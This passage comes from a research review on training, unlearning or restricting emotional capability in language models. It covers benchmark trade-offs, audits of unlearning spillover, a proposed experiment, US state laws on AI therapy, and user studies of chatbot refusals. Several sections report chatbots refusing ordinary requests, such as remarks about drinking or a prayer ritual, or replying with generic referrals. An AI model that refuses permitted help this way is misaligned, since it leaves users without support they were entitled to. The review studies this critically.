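Both methods worsened performance on some tests. Fine-tuning lowered the MMLU score from 84.4% to 80.2% but left HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, almost unchanged. The long prompt slightly raised MMLU but lowered HellaSwag from 62.1% to 57.1%, compared with the minimal prompt. It also nearly doubled refusals of the safe requests in XSTest, from 12.4% to 24.0%.

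Without a prompt, the fine-tuned model refused only 3.6% of those safe requests, compared with 13.2% for the original. But it also refused only 17% of XSTest's unsafe requests, compared with 59%. It refused every request in SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of unsafe requests. Barmina and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't generalise well beyond its five subjects, but this doesn't easily explain the SORRY-Bench result, because SORRY-Bench also goes well beyond those subjects.

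The two tests used different judging models, so another possibility is that the judges classified the supportive template differently. If the XSTest judge often counted the template as an answer, the model could have given it in response to safe requests too, despite the low refusal rate on them. The bereaved user might then receive the template instead of her email, and a test of this kind might not record a refusal.

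### How ordinary training can affect care

A developer can also damage emotional behaviour without meaning to change it. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been further trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general assistant tasks and another on 5,000 examples of programming. They measured whether the models took others' interests into account, which is close to competence with feelings but not the same, since a model can understand what someone feels and give it no weight. The table shows scores in percent.

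| Test | Before fine-tuning | After assistant tasks | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion for animals, 30 English questions | 60.2 | 35.7 | 65.2 |
| Moral reasoning, 67 English questions | 58.0 | 46.4 | 71.9 |
| Moral reasoning, 201 questions in English, Malay and Hindi | Not tested | 52.3 | 51.2 |

On the English moral reasoning test, the model trained on assistant tasks scored 25.5 points lower than the one trained on programming. Training on assistant tasks lowered the starting score by 11.6 points, which is less than half of that gap. The rest of the gap exists because training on programming raised the score by 13.9 points.

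The gap disappeared on the multilingual test. Seawell and colleagues attribute this mainly to Hindi. The programming model answered Hindi questions in Hindi more often than the other model did, and replies in Hindi scored lower for both models. However, the programming model led by only 2.8 points on the English questions in the same run, which could easily be chance. Both runs had 67 English questions, apparently the same ones, so language cannot explain why the gap shrank from 25.5 points to 2.8, and the larger figure may not be reliable.

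The result on compassion for animals is more robust. The programming model scored about 32 points higher in English and 26 points higher in other languages, even though all the fine-tuning data was in English. In a version of the experiment that used reinforcement learning and a different set of assistant tasks, the programming model also scored higher, at 30.3% to 15.4%, although different systems graded the two models' answers.

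It is less clear that helpfulness was to blame. The assistant examples came from a dataset known to contain errors, and 2 of the 20 replies that the team inspected after this training were partly garbled. The model's score on the control questions also fell from 56% to 22%, which suggests general damage. The team did not test a third kind of training data, so it is unclear whether assistant tasks are unusually harmful or programming is unusually harmless.

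The replies suggest what a loss of care might look like. In one example, a user admitted to snapping at a grandmother with dementia who kept repeating her questions. The model trained on assistant tasks gave a stiff, report-like answer with statistics about agitated behaviour. The model trained on programming suggested acknowledging the grandmother's feelings and thinking about what fears might be behind her questions. Seawell and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the difference, so it is probably not typical.

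They suggest that assistant tasks interfere with compassion because a model represents the two in similar ways, whereas it represents programming more differently. They did not measure this overlap. If they are right, damage can also spread from ordinary conversation into the emotional domain.

### The case that emotional behaviour is cheap to change

The Gemma result supports the view that changing emotional behaviour does little damage. Training on a few hundred examples almost eliminated a conspicuous emotional habit and changed the model's internal representations, and none of the tests showed a loss. Cold training had a similar result for tone in three models from different companies. Both kinds of training changed one aspect of a reply and kept the task the same, which may be why they did so little damage. By contrast, a filter that discards a whole letter because it expresses grief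 also removes its examples of tact and grammar.

Small or poor training sets often explain the costs that did appear. PsychoSafe's fine-tuned model learned from only 14 model answers. The assistant data in *Helpfulness Hurts* was of poor quality. Warm training became safer when Cheung and Yang chose better examples. On this view, most of the spillover comes from careless training, which developers can avoid.

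Many developers may not need anything more drastic. A company that doesn't want its model to claim to suffer, or to act like a user's friend, wants to change the emotions and tone the model expresses and has no reason to impair its understanding of grief.

### Why none of this removes the domain

The weakness of this case is that these models may all have kept their understanding of feelings. Gemma's unchanged EmoBench score is the best evidence that its training did no harm, but it also shows that the training did not remove the domain, so it is not evidence that removing the domain would be safe.

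The results support the claim that a model can be made more or less emotional with little loss of capability, but only for the sense of "emotional" that each experiment altered. The Gemma experiment supports it for expressed distress, and the comparison by Ishikawa and colleagues is consistent with that. The cold training results support it for tone, at least when capability is measured by factual accuracy. The warm training results are evidence against it, because a change meant to affect only style also reduced factual accuracy, although Cheung and Yang's work suggests that better data can limit such effects.

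The evidence on competence is less encouraging. PsychoSafe's prompt improved the model's responses to distress with modest drawbacks, but it relied on what the model already understood. Fine-tuning the same behaviour into the model made it worse at judging what a person needed. *Helpfulness Hurts* is weak evidence that care overlaps with ordinary conversation, and the emotion features in Claude are stronger evidence that a model uses such features in many everyday tasks. Neither study measured what happens when a model loses that understanding.

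The method used to train distress out of Gemma might not work for removing a competence either. For each puzzle, the calm reply was at least as useful as the frustrated one, so the model could lose its distress without getting worse at the task. To train away an understanding of grief, a developer would need pairs in which the preferred reply shows less of that understanding, which for the bereavement email would be the worse reply.

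## Audits: finding and predicting hidden damage

If unlearning made a model worse at writing the bereavement email, its developer might not notice. Researchers usually check for spillover with general benchmarks such as MMLU, which contains no requests for emails. Audits search for damage more deliberately. Some look for it after unlearning, and one tries to predict it beforehand.

### Why a general score can hide a loss

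MMLU's 57 subjects contain roughly 14,000 questions, according to *ICCU* (2026). If unlearning lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points in one subject of average size and changes nothing else, the overall score falls by only 40/57, or about 0.7 points.

A small change in a benchmark score could easily be chance. In a comparison of two unlearned models in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026), the difference in MMLU scores had a standard error of about 0.6 points. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, the standard error was about 5.5 points, so a drop of 3.7 points (six problems) was weak evidence of damage. Comparing the models question by question would detect smaller differences, because both answer the same questions.

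An overall score also doesn't show where a loss occurred. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) presents a method that cut a Qwen model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.8% to 37.8%. Accuracy on hazardous chemistry and cybersecurity fell by only about half a point each, but the model kept 96.2% of its general utility. Something outside those two subjects must have declined more, but the utility figure doesn't show what.

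Benchmark questions also tend to be far from the forget set. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, moved them closer by putting an example from WMDP before each MMLU question, which mixes harmless and forbidden material as BLUR does. A model unlearned with RMU scored 56.4% on the ordinary questions but 29.4% on the combined ones, where guessing would score 25%. The prefix itself probably explains part of the drop, because a model unlearned with the team's own method, which they designed to avoid this problem, also fell from 56.6% to 43.0%.

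A milder test, in which the researchers added only a short cue related to hazardous biology, gives a cleaner comparison. The RMU model scored 50.0% and their own model 56.2%. In one example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but answered "This is a saaaa" when the question came after a preface that mentioned biosecurity.

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) reports that some unlearning methods damage written answers more than multiple-choice accuracy suggests. A model only has to rank one letter above three others to answer a multiple-choice question, but it has to generate hundreds of tokens to write an email, and an early mistake can spoil the rest.

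### Searching for knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, looked for specific questions that a model could no longer answer. They call a question a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

1. The question is valid and well formed.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The information in the forget set would not answer it.

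The last condition is meant to separate spillover from intended removal.

The researchers tested four methods on models with 7 billion parameters. For RMU, they used biology papers as the forget set. For the other three, they used 50 harmful examples on subjects such as drug abuse and weapons. Of these three, LLMU and GAKL build on gradient ascent, and NPOGD combines NPO with training on a retain set.

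To search near the forget set, they picked keywords from it and had a language model write harmless questions about them. If a harmful text described mixing chemicals, for example, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. To search further away, they used reinforcement learning:

1. Start with a question related to either the forget set or the retain set.
2. Have a second model turn it into a new question, and give that question to the unlearned model.
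3. Have a judging model assign a reward from 0 to 10. A valid question that produces gibberish earns 10, and an invalid question earns 0.
4. Train the second model to write questions that earn high rewards, with a bonus for variety.
5. Keep the questions that earned 10, then remove near-duplicates and any that overlap with the forget set.

The table shows scores before and after unlearning. MT-Bench tests open-ended conversation. It and the last two columns use a scale up to 10.

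| Method | MMLU | MT-Bench | Questions near the forget set | Questions found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 0.535 → 0.512 | 6.7 → 5.1 | 7.3 → 3.5 | 5.9 → 1.1 |
| GAKL | 0.535 → 0.516 | 6.7 → 5.5 | 7.3 → 2.3 | 6.1 → 1.1 |
| NPOGD | 0.535 → 0.536 | 6.7 → 6.0 | 7.3 → 3.7 | 6.2 → 1.2 |
| RMU | 0.585 → 0.574 | 7.3 → 7.0 | 7.8 → 4.5 | 7.7 → 1.0 |

MMLU scores barely changed for any method, while the quality of answers to questions near the forget set fell by roughly half. MT-Bench scores reflected more of the damage from the three methods other than RMU, probably because MT-Bench requires written answers.

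After RMU, 74 of the 75 questions found by search (98.7%) received the lowest possible score. The search rewarded questions that made the model produce gibberish, and the researchers kept only those with the highest reward, so this percentage does not measure how often the model would fail in ordinary use. If a model failed on one ordinary request in 10,000, a search that collected 75 of those failures would still give a rate near 100%. The result shows that such questions exist and that a search can find them.

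The questions near the forget set are a fairer test, because the researchers wrote them without seeing the unlearned model's answers. After RMU, 45.7% of the answers to these questions received the lowest score. This figure doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use either, since few people ask questions built around keywords from hazardous biology.

### Where the holes were

The holes from RMU were mostly about viruses, vaccines and related research. The holes from the other three methods covered cooking, law, entertainment, folklore, psychology and personal development. When asked what made it feel most alive, the LLMU model replied that it had no feelings, then added that marrying one's parent is illegal in many countries.

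The harmful examples cover several loosely related subjects, so they are arguably a more diffuse forget set than the biology papers. Ko and colleagues' results don't establish that this caused the wider damage, because they never used the same method on both sets, and the retain sets, base models and starting questions for the search also differed. For the three methods with wider damage, many starting questions came from TruthfulQA's questions on common misconceptions, which may explain why folklore appeared in the results.

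A hole can also depend on the form of a text rather than its subject. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that take both images and text. The researchers extracted patterns from harmful answers, such as giving step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B", and used them to write requests about cooking, gardening and daily routines. After RMU, the response quality of LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 7.17 to 1.47 out of 10 on these requests. Its scores on two general tests hardly changed or rose slightly, but its score on a third fell from 39.56 to 31.69.

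Removing the emotional wellbeing domain from a model could cause severe damage of this kind. Supportive replies often address the reader directly, acknowledge a difficulty and suggest a small next step, as does a good reply to someone whose code won't run.

### How stable the damage was

Ko and colleagues repeated the LLMU experiment with a lower learning rate, updating all the model's parameters instead of a small add-on. Over three training runs, one judging model's average score for answer quality near the forget set fell from 7.3 to 5.2, and two other judging models gave similar results. MT-Bench scores hardly changed. But the score of 5.2 had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a single run is a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

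The damage also depended heavily on when training stopped. After 600 steps of the original LLMU run, the model still gave harmful replies to two of the 50 examples in the forget set (4%), and the quality of nearby harmless answers was 7.0, close to the original 7.3. After 740 steps, the harmful replies had stopped, but quality had dropped by about half, to 3.4. The 600-step model was damaged too, since the search found questions that it answered with gibberish.

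### Repairing the holes

A developer who finds questions that the model now answers badly could train it on them. Ko and colleagues tried two versions of this repair on the LLMU model. Ordinary training raised the quality of answers to nearby questions from 3.5 to 7.5, but the model again gave harmful replies to 10% of the forget set. Training it to match the original model's outputs raised quality to 7.2, but harmful replies returned for 90% of the forget set.

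The researchers then searched for new holes and again kept the worst questions they found. Of these, 65.5% got the lowest score after ordinary training, compared with 15.0% after the other repair. That repair had largely undone the unlearning, so its lower figure is not much of a success.

They also started again from the original model three times, each time adding some of the latest model's holes to the retain set. Harmful replies stayed at zero, but the quality of nearby answers went from 3.5 to 6.1, then 2.4, then 4.7. Each new search still found many bad failures.

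Ko and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion, where fixing one layer of holes exposes another. Their procedure may exaggerate the effect, though. To keep the retain set at 817 questions, they replaced 700 of its original questions with holes, which removed protection from whatever those 700 had covered. Some of the ups and downs could also be chance, because results varied considerably between runs.

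You et al. designed a method to prevent holes in a model's capabilities. Before unlearning text, it filters out the activation patterns that are common across many texts. With LLaVA, it kept response quality at 7.07 and reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 65% to zero. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it also preserved quality, but the success rate of harmful requests rose from 17% to 80.33%. They suggest that the filter wrongly treated the model's refusals as a common pattern, and that a smaller model has less capacity to represent content and form separately.

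### Measuring damage by distance

Dividing questions into near and far hides how quickly damage fades with distance. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this in much finer steps. They took 584 topics from WMDP's biology questions, found the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write multiple-choice questions about those articles. This produced 352,961 different questions.

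The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy fell most near the target, and with nearly all the methods the losses shrank farther from it. Two of the methods caused large losses at every distance, although earlier MMLU tests of the same eight unlearned models had found little damage. The pattern for each method hardly changed when they tried one method on three other models and another on one of those three. The pattern of damage may therefore depend more on the method than on the model.

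Accuracy on the original WMDP questions fell much further than accuracy on questions about the closest articles. Rinberg and colleagues interpret this as a failure to remove the concept rather than as precise removal, because the model could still answer differently worded questions on the same topics.

They measure the distance between two articles by the similarity of their numerical summaries, which reflects words as well as meaning. For Agent Orange, a herbicide used in war, the nearest articles included the colour orange and an album called Agent Orange. For emotional wellbeing, the measure could make the opposite mistake and place the bereavement email far from a memoir about mourning, because most of the email's words concern dates and a presentation.

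The team also checked these distances against human judgments. When one topic was very close to the target and another was distant, workers identified the closer one 85% to 97% of the time. When both were distant, they did no better than chance. People can therefore sort topics by distance into a few broad bands, but not into a thousand steps.

### Predicting damage before unlearning

All these audits require an already unlearned model. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) tried to predict the damage from the texts alone. They sorted Wikipedia passages into 10 groups by topic and drew 10 forget sets of 50 passages from each group. They unlearned each of the 100 forget sets separately from Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to imitate an adjusted version of its own predictions.

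Damage decreased with distance from the forget set in all six combinations of model and method but did not disappear. For Llama with gradient ascent, perplexity rose by an average factor of 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other passages from the same group, and 2.42 on passages from other groups.

To compare forget sets, the researchers divide the damage elsewhere by the amount of forgetting:

ρ = log(perplexity after / perplexity before, on other text) / log(perplexity after / perplexity before, on the forget set)

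Since the logarithm of perplexity is the loss, ρ is the rise in loss on other text divided by the rise in loss on the forget set. A value of 0 means that the other text was unharmed, and 1 means that it suffered as much as the forget set. The reported averages give these rough values:

- same group: log 3.80 / log 5.20 = 1.335 / 1.649 ≈ 0.81
- other groups: log 2.42 / log 5.20 = 0.884 / 1.649 ≈ 0.54

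For every unit of loss that gradient ascent added to the forget set, it added about half a unit to text on other subjects. These values come from averages over many runs, so they may differ from the average of ρ.

They also come from the crudest of the three methods, which has no retain term. NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage, but they also caused much less forgetting, raising perplexity on the forget set by factors of only 1.05 to 1.65. When forgetting is that weak, ρ becomes unstable. For example, if perplexity rises by 5% on the forget set, ρ is 0.80 when the rise elsewhere is 4% and 0.61 when it is 3%.

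Perplexity may also overstate how much useful knowledge is lost outside the forget set. Su and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and tested Llama on them after unlearning with gradient ascent. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the forget set, 3.6 on passages from the same group as the forget set and 2.9 on passages from other groups. The last two drops are 39% and 31% of the drop on the forget set, well below the values of ρ.

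The researchers calculated 80 features of each forget set and the text to be tested, such as their length and variety and the distance between their average representations. They trained three kinds of statistical model to predict ρ from these features, and always tested them on a topic group left out of training.

The best predictor for each combination explained 53% to 87% of the variation in ρ in tests that held out each of nine groups in turn. On a tenth group, held back until the end, the best predictors explained 58% to 89%. These figures somewhat overstate what a developer could expect, because the developer would have to choose a predictor without knowing which would do best. On the tenth group, one predictor explained only 26% of the variation for Qwen with gradient ascent.

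A developer might mainly want to rank forget sets from safest to riskiest, but the paper's figures conflict on how well its predictions do this. It reports rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL. Elsewhere, it reports only 0.54 to 0.59 for Llama across all three methods, apparently from the same kind of test. The predictions are clearly better than guessing, but it is unclear by how much.

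The most useful single feature was the distance between the two sets of text, and performance fell more on closer text. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) describes another score that researchers can calculate in advance. It uses signals from inside the model and predicts how hard a text will be to forget, but not what else the model will lose.

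Su and colleagues' predictor has been tested only on fairly bounded domains, which is a serious limitation for emotional wellbeing. When they grouped the passages by topic, they discarded every passage that did not clearly belong to a group. This makes sense for a first test, but a diffuse domain consists largely of such passages.

### A proposal for a fair comparison

None of these audits compares a diffuse domain with a bounded one. The closest published comparison is *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), in which Atil, Gupta and Passonneau unlearned dangerous knowledge and toxicity in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A method similar to RMU reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%, compared with 6% to 24% for a method designed for toxicity, so using the same method on both targets doesn't ensure equal forgetting. The researchers measured retained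 ability only with MMLU, which could have missed most of the spillover.

The following design is a proposal, assembled mostly from methods in published studies.

Researchers would remove virology, emotional wellbeing and, as a control, cookery, each from a separate copy of the same model. Cookery is common in everyday requests but fairly easy to recognise. If removing cookery caused as little damage as removing virology, but removing emotional wellbeing caused much more, everyday use alone could not explain the difference. They would test every copy on all three domains, as *Where, What, and How to Forget* does with three hazards.

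**Equal forget sets.** The forget sets would contain the same number of tokens, in texts of similar length that the original model predicts about equally well. *Confess What You Know* (2026) warns that trying to remove text a model has barely learned can cause large updates and needless damage. Equal forget sets would cover a smaller share of a larger domain, so a second round of the experiment could enlarge each set until the model also forgot held-out texts from the domain.

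**Equal forgetting.** Wybitul and colleagues stopped unlearning biology soon after the loss on it passed that of a model trained without biology, because they attribute any further rise to general damage. The same reference model could provide a common scale:

f = (loss after unlearning − original loss) / (reference model's loss − original loss)

The researchers would compare the copies at the same value of f, such as 0.5 or 1. In an invented example, the original model's loss is 2.0 on both virology and emotional wellbeing, and the reference models' losses are 2.8 and 2.2 respectively. At f = 0.5, the loss would be 2.4 for virology and 2.1 for emotional wellbeing. The gap for emotional wellbeing is plausibly smaller because a model can learn much about feelings from other text. They should also compare the copies at an equal rise in loss, because the two comparisons could have different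 results.

Each domain would need its own reference model, so the models would have to be fairly small, but still large enough to write a usable email.

**A ladder of tasks.** Each copy would attempt tasks at increasing distances from the removed domain:

| Distance | Emotional wellbeing | Virology | Cookery (control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | Comfort a user whose father has died | Explain how influenza enters a cell | Explain how to make a white sauce |
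| Close | Write a condolence card | Explain how a vaccine works | Suggest a substitute for eggs |
| Relevant, but not the topic | Write the bereavement email | Plan a school trip during a flu outbreak | Plan a weekend's shopping for six guests |
| Loosely related | Turn down a colleague's invitation | Summarise an article on hospital cleaning | Describe a restaurant in a short story |
| Unrelated | Put a list of dates in order | Put a list of dates in order | Put a list of dates in order |

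Five levels should be enough, because Rinberg and colleagues' workers ranked distant topics poorly. A panel would assign tasks to levels before seeing any results. Most tasks should come from a random sample of real requests, so that the failure rate reflects what users would experience. A search like Ko and colleagues' could find rarer failures, with the results reported separately.

Human raters would see replies from the original and unlearned models in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and decide whether they would use each one. Automatic judges can recognise gibberish, but they may not notice that a condolence email is slightly too cheerful. Rinberg and colleagues used human workers to check their questions, not the models' replies.

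The study would need ratings of each model's replies to about 1,100 requests at each level to detect a fall from 80% to 75% in usable replies with the usual statistical standards. The researchers should also repeat the unlearning several times with at least two methods, because Ko and colleagues' results varied widely between runs and Rinberg and colleagues' varied between methods.

**Separate tests of ability and willingness.** You et al. recorded refusals and response quality separately. After RMU, LLaVA refused only 2.9% of harmless requests, but its response quality averaged 1.47. After another method, PO, it refused 32.5% and its quality averaged 3.96. RMU's failures were therefore mostly bad answers, while many of PO's were refusals.

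For the bereavement email, raters would record whether the model wrote an email, declined, or offered something else, such as a helpline number, and would judge quality only if it wrote one. The researchers could then supply the first sentence of the email and let the model continue, and ask it to choose between a tactful draft and a tactless one. A model that declines the request but passes both tests probably still has the ability, whereas one that writes a poor email and chooses the tactless draft has probably lost it. Brief retraining would show whether the loss was permanent.

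It would be best to report forgetting, ability and willingness separately. Atil and colleagues multiply forgetting by retained ability to get one score, so a model that scores 0.9 on forgetting and 0.5 on ability ties with one that scores the reverse. Xu and colleagues warn that the way researchers combine scores can change which method looks better.

If diffuse domains are harder to remove cleanly, the damage from removing emotional wellbeing should fade more slowly down the ladder than the damage from removing virology or cookery. Damage that faded equally fast for all three, at the same level of forgetting, would be good evidence against this idea, at least for the methods tested.

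### Who decides what is adjacent

The main difficulty with this proposal is that people disagree about what belongs in the adjacent set of a diffuse domain. A model's failure to write the bereavement email counts as successful removal if the email is in the domain, but as spillover if it is in the adjacent set.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular texts and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour those texts represent. Under their definition, a model that has unlearned a concept should match one trained without any example of it. They acknowledge that listing every example may be impossible in practice, and that a partial list does not determine which concept the developer meant to remove. For example, a set of memoirs about mourning could represent grief,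 emotional wellbeing or first-person writing.

The same problem affects the fourth condition for a knowledge hole, which excludes questions that can be answered from the forget set. Ko and colleagues began with 1,000 questions near their biology papers, and only 105 remained after they applied this condition and removed invalid questions. They think so many dropped out because the papers contain a lot of harmless information. Letters and memoirs contain more everyday material, so a similar filter might exclude the bereavement email and most other tasks in the middle of the ladder.

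Disagreement could also change the result of the proposed comparison. Suppose a model fails 200 requests after unlearning emotional wellbeing. A panel that places 40 of them inside the domain would count 160 cases of spillover, while a panel that places 150 inside would count 50. For virology, two panels would probably give similar counts.

Before the experiment, the researchers could ask several panels to define the domain, including people who work with bereaved families and people who answer office email. They would then calculate the spillover under each definition. The broadest definition counts the most failures as intended. If removing emotional wellbeing still caused more spillover than removing virology under that definition, the panels' disagreement would not affect the conclusion. If the result depended on the definition, the developer would have to decide whether the model should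 be able to write the bereavement email before anyone could say how much damage the removal had done.

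## Observation: what happens when chatbots hold back on emotional subjects

Companies that run chatbots restrict emotional conversation without removing the model's ability to have it. They give the model instructions, train it to respond in certain ways, and add separate software that interrupts risky conversations. Evidence about these restrictions comes from people who have encountered them and from tests that simulate users in distress.

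### Why developers hold back

*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), by Chatterjee, a reporter for the US public radio network NPR, describes the death of a 29-year-old woman who had confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. The case shows why a company might not want its chatbot to be the only place a user discloses such thoughts. It does not establish that ChatGPT caused her death, and she might have told nobody if the chatbot had refused to talk. The law firm ZwillGen notes several lawsuits in which plaintiffs allege that chatbots facilitated suicide, fostered dependency or put engagement before safety.

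*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users in July 2025, that comes to about 1.05 million people.

### Where three state laws draw the line

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as any service provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help material that is not presented as therapy.

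"Improve" is a broad word. A chat that cheers up a lonely user arguably improves her mental health, so a lot depends on the company's purpose in offering the chatbot. The exemption for peer support probably doesn't apply to chatbots, because it covers services from individuals who have been through mental illness or addiction.

The act also restricts therapists, who may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records but may not let it detect emotions or engage in therapeutic communication with clients. Therapeutic communication covers empathy and reassurance in response to distress, but only in a clinical or professional setting. A sympathetic sentence that is lawful when a chatbot helps someone draft an email could therefore break the law in a therapist's app. The ban on detecting emotions is harder to apply. Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion signals in Claude even during practical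 requests, such as one about a dose of painkillers, so a therapist who uses a language model to tidy up session notes might struggle to obey the ban if a court read it literally.

The Nevada Legislature's *AB406* (2025) forbids claims that would lead a person to believe that an AI system can provide mental health care or is qualified to do so. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025), the law also bans offering systems designed to provide professional care such as therapy. A general assistant that never claims to be a therapist seems to fall outside the law, even if many people use it as one. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the law could deny residents a safe and effective new treatment, but the strength of that objection depends on the evidence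 that AI treatment works.

California permits emotional conversation but regulates the chatbots that are good at it. Its law, SB 243, defines these "companion chatbots" by their human-like responses and their capability of "meeting a user's social needs" over repeated interactions, according to ZwillGen. The text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that people can also sue for damages of at least $1,000.

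Before the governor signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that this definition might also cover website chatbots and virtual assistants. Because the definition is based on capability, a general model becomes more likely to qualify as it gets better at handling people.

None of the three laws requires a developer to remove knowledge of emotion from a model, and none seems aimed at requests like the bereavement email. A cautious company might still restrict more than the law requires, because it risks a lawsuit if its chatbot says too much to someone in crisis, but probably only a complaint if the chatbot declines to write an email.

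### What users and clinicians object to

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States about chatbot refusals. The respondents were 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals. Thirteen of the users had experienced a refusal. The researchers then interviewed six users and ten professionals.

Several users encountered ordinary over-refusal and felt that the chatbot had misread them. One man remarked that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young. The chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. Another user was thinking about how to use a prayer in a ritual when the chatbot said it couldn't break curses.

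Softer refusals did not solve the problem. One woman said she felt ashamed when a chatbot bluntly told her it couldn't talk about something, but she came to prefer blunt refusals because she could recognise them. When stock phrases appeared in a seemingly friendly reply, she found it harder to tell what was going on, and she felt the phrases spoiled the voice she relied on for support.

Users also disliked generic referrals. The man who had mentioned his drinking found it infantilising to be told he could see a doctor. The woman worried that calling 988, the US crisis line, might bring police to her door, and she said that advice to take a walk outside ignored the circumstances of disabled people. But another man, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry at the time but later decided that ChatGPT had been right to send him for help.

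The woman had used ChatGPT for administrative tasks and moved on to very personal conversations after a parent died. If other people do the same, a chatbot that drafts the bereavement email but declines to talk about the death would turn away people it had already helped.

The professionals understood these complaints. One said that a bare crisis number could make people feel as though the AI were hanging up on them. They still generally favoured referral to people, for three reasons. Their ethics require them first to do no harm, and nobody can predict what a model will write or how a distressed person will take it. They doubted that software could judge someone's mood the way a person in the same room can. And a therapist who upsets a client, for instance by calling the police, can draw on their relationship to repair the trust.

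In their own practice, though, they respond by degrees rather than simply refusing or answering. One described asking a client about suicidal plans, intent, means and access, and becoming more concerned with each worrying answer. Another, shown a question about where to buy methamphetamine, said she would first ask what the person hoped to get from it. Several wanted chatbots to offer more specific referrals, such as local services or a choice between two crisis lines.

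On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), professionals gave the refusals they read about an average rating of 4.07 (standard deviation 1.70), and users gave them 3.64 (standard deviation 1.92). Ratings varied so much within each group that the difference between the averages could easily be due to chance. Both groups thought the long-term effects were better than the immediate ones. The scenarios came from news stories and Reddit posts, which mostly describe bad experiences, and the participants were volunteers. The study is therefore useful for understanding how refusals can hurt people, but not for estimating how often they do.

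Tang and colleagues worry that laws such as California's crisis referral requirement may make the problem worse by rewarding standard replies that are easy to defend in court.

### The argument against abrupt refusals

Ni and Yang argue that a refusal can itself injure someone. They call this abrupt refusal secondary harm, meaning psychological harm caused when a chatbot suddenly ends an emotional conversation for safety reasons. Their argument has four steps:

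1. People who confide in a chatbot can come to trust it and feel attached to it.
2. In therapy, ending treatment without a transition counts as abandonment, because it can cause distress and mistrust, especially in people who have experienced rejection or trauma.
3. Safety software tends to interrupt when a user is most distressed, so the break comes when she most needs continuity.
4. She may feel rejected or ashamed, and may then be less willing to seek help from anyone.

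Ni and Yang describe their paper as a viewpoint and do not measure any of this. Their main example is one anonymous post on the social network RedNote, by a user who felt that a chatbot had shown complete empathy until a safety warning interrupted. Their argument depends most on the second step, which relies on an analogy. They accept that a chatbot and its user do not form a therapeutic alliance, because they have no shared goals, informed consent or professional accountability, but argue that the user may experience the break in much the same way as a break in such an alliance. The interviews offer some support, since one man told Tang and colleagues that a refusal had felt like losing a friend. The fourth step has less support. One user in the interviews switched to another chatbot after a refusal.

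One proposal is to replace the sudden stop with a staged ending. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis, acknowledge the user's distress, describe the rule that applies, and offer two to four safe options, such as drafting a message to a trusted person. It would make clear that the limit comes from its design, not from anything the user did.

This might work, but several of the proposed sample lines, such as "I can hear how strong this feels", could become the kind of stock phrase that the woman in the interviews learned to distrust. Similarly, the supportive refusals from PsychoSafe's fine-tuned model often followed a template that did not fit the request. Researchers could randomly assign users to an abrupt or a staged refusal and later ask them whether they had sought help elsewhere. Ni and Yang call for this kind of research.

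### Too little help in a crisis

Crisis tests are not full of refusals, as they would be if restriction mainly made chatbots refuse. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and, for each conversation, a weighted list of things a good reply should do. A panel of three other models judges each model's final reply, and the score is the share of the total weight that the reply earns.

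The best model scored 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Reference replies that clinicians had revised while consulting the list of criteria scored 98.7%. This shows that the criteria can be met, but not how well a clinician would do without the list. The table gives the share earned in each area, and the best scores in different rows may come from different models.

| Area | Median model (%) | Best model (%) |
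|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2 | 99.2 |
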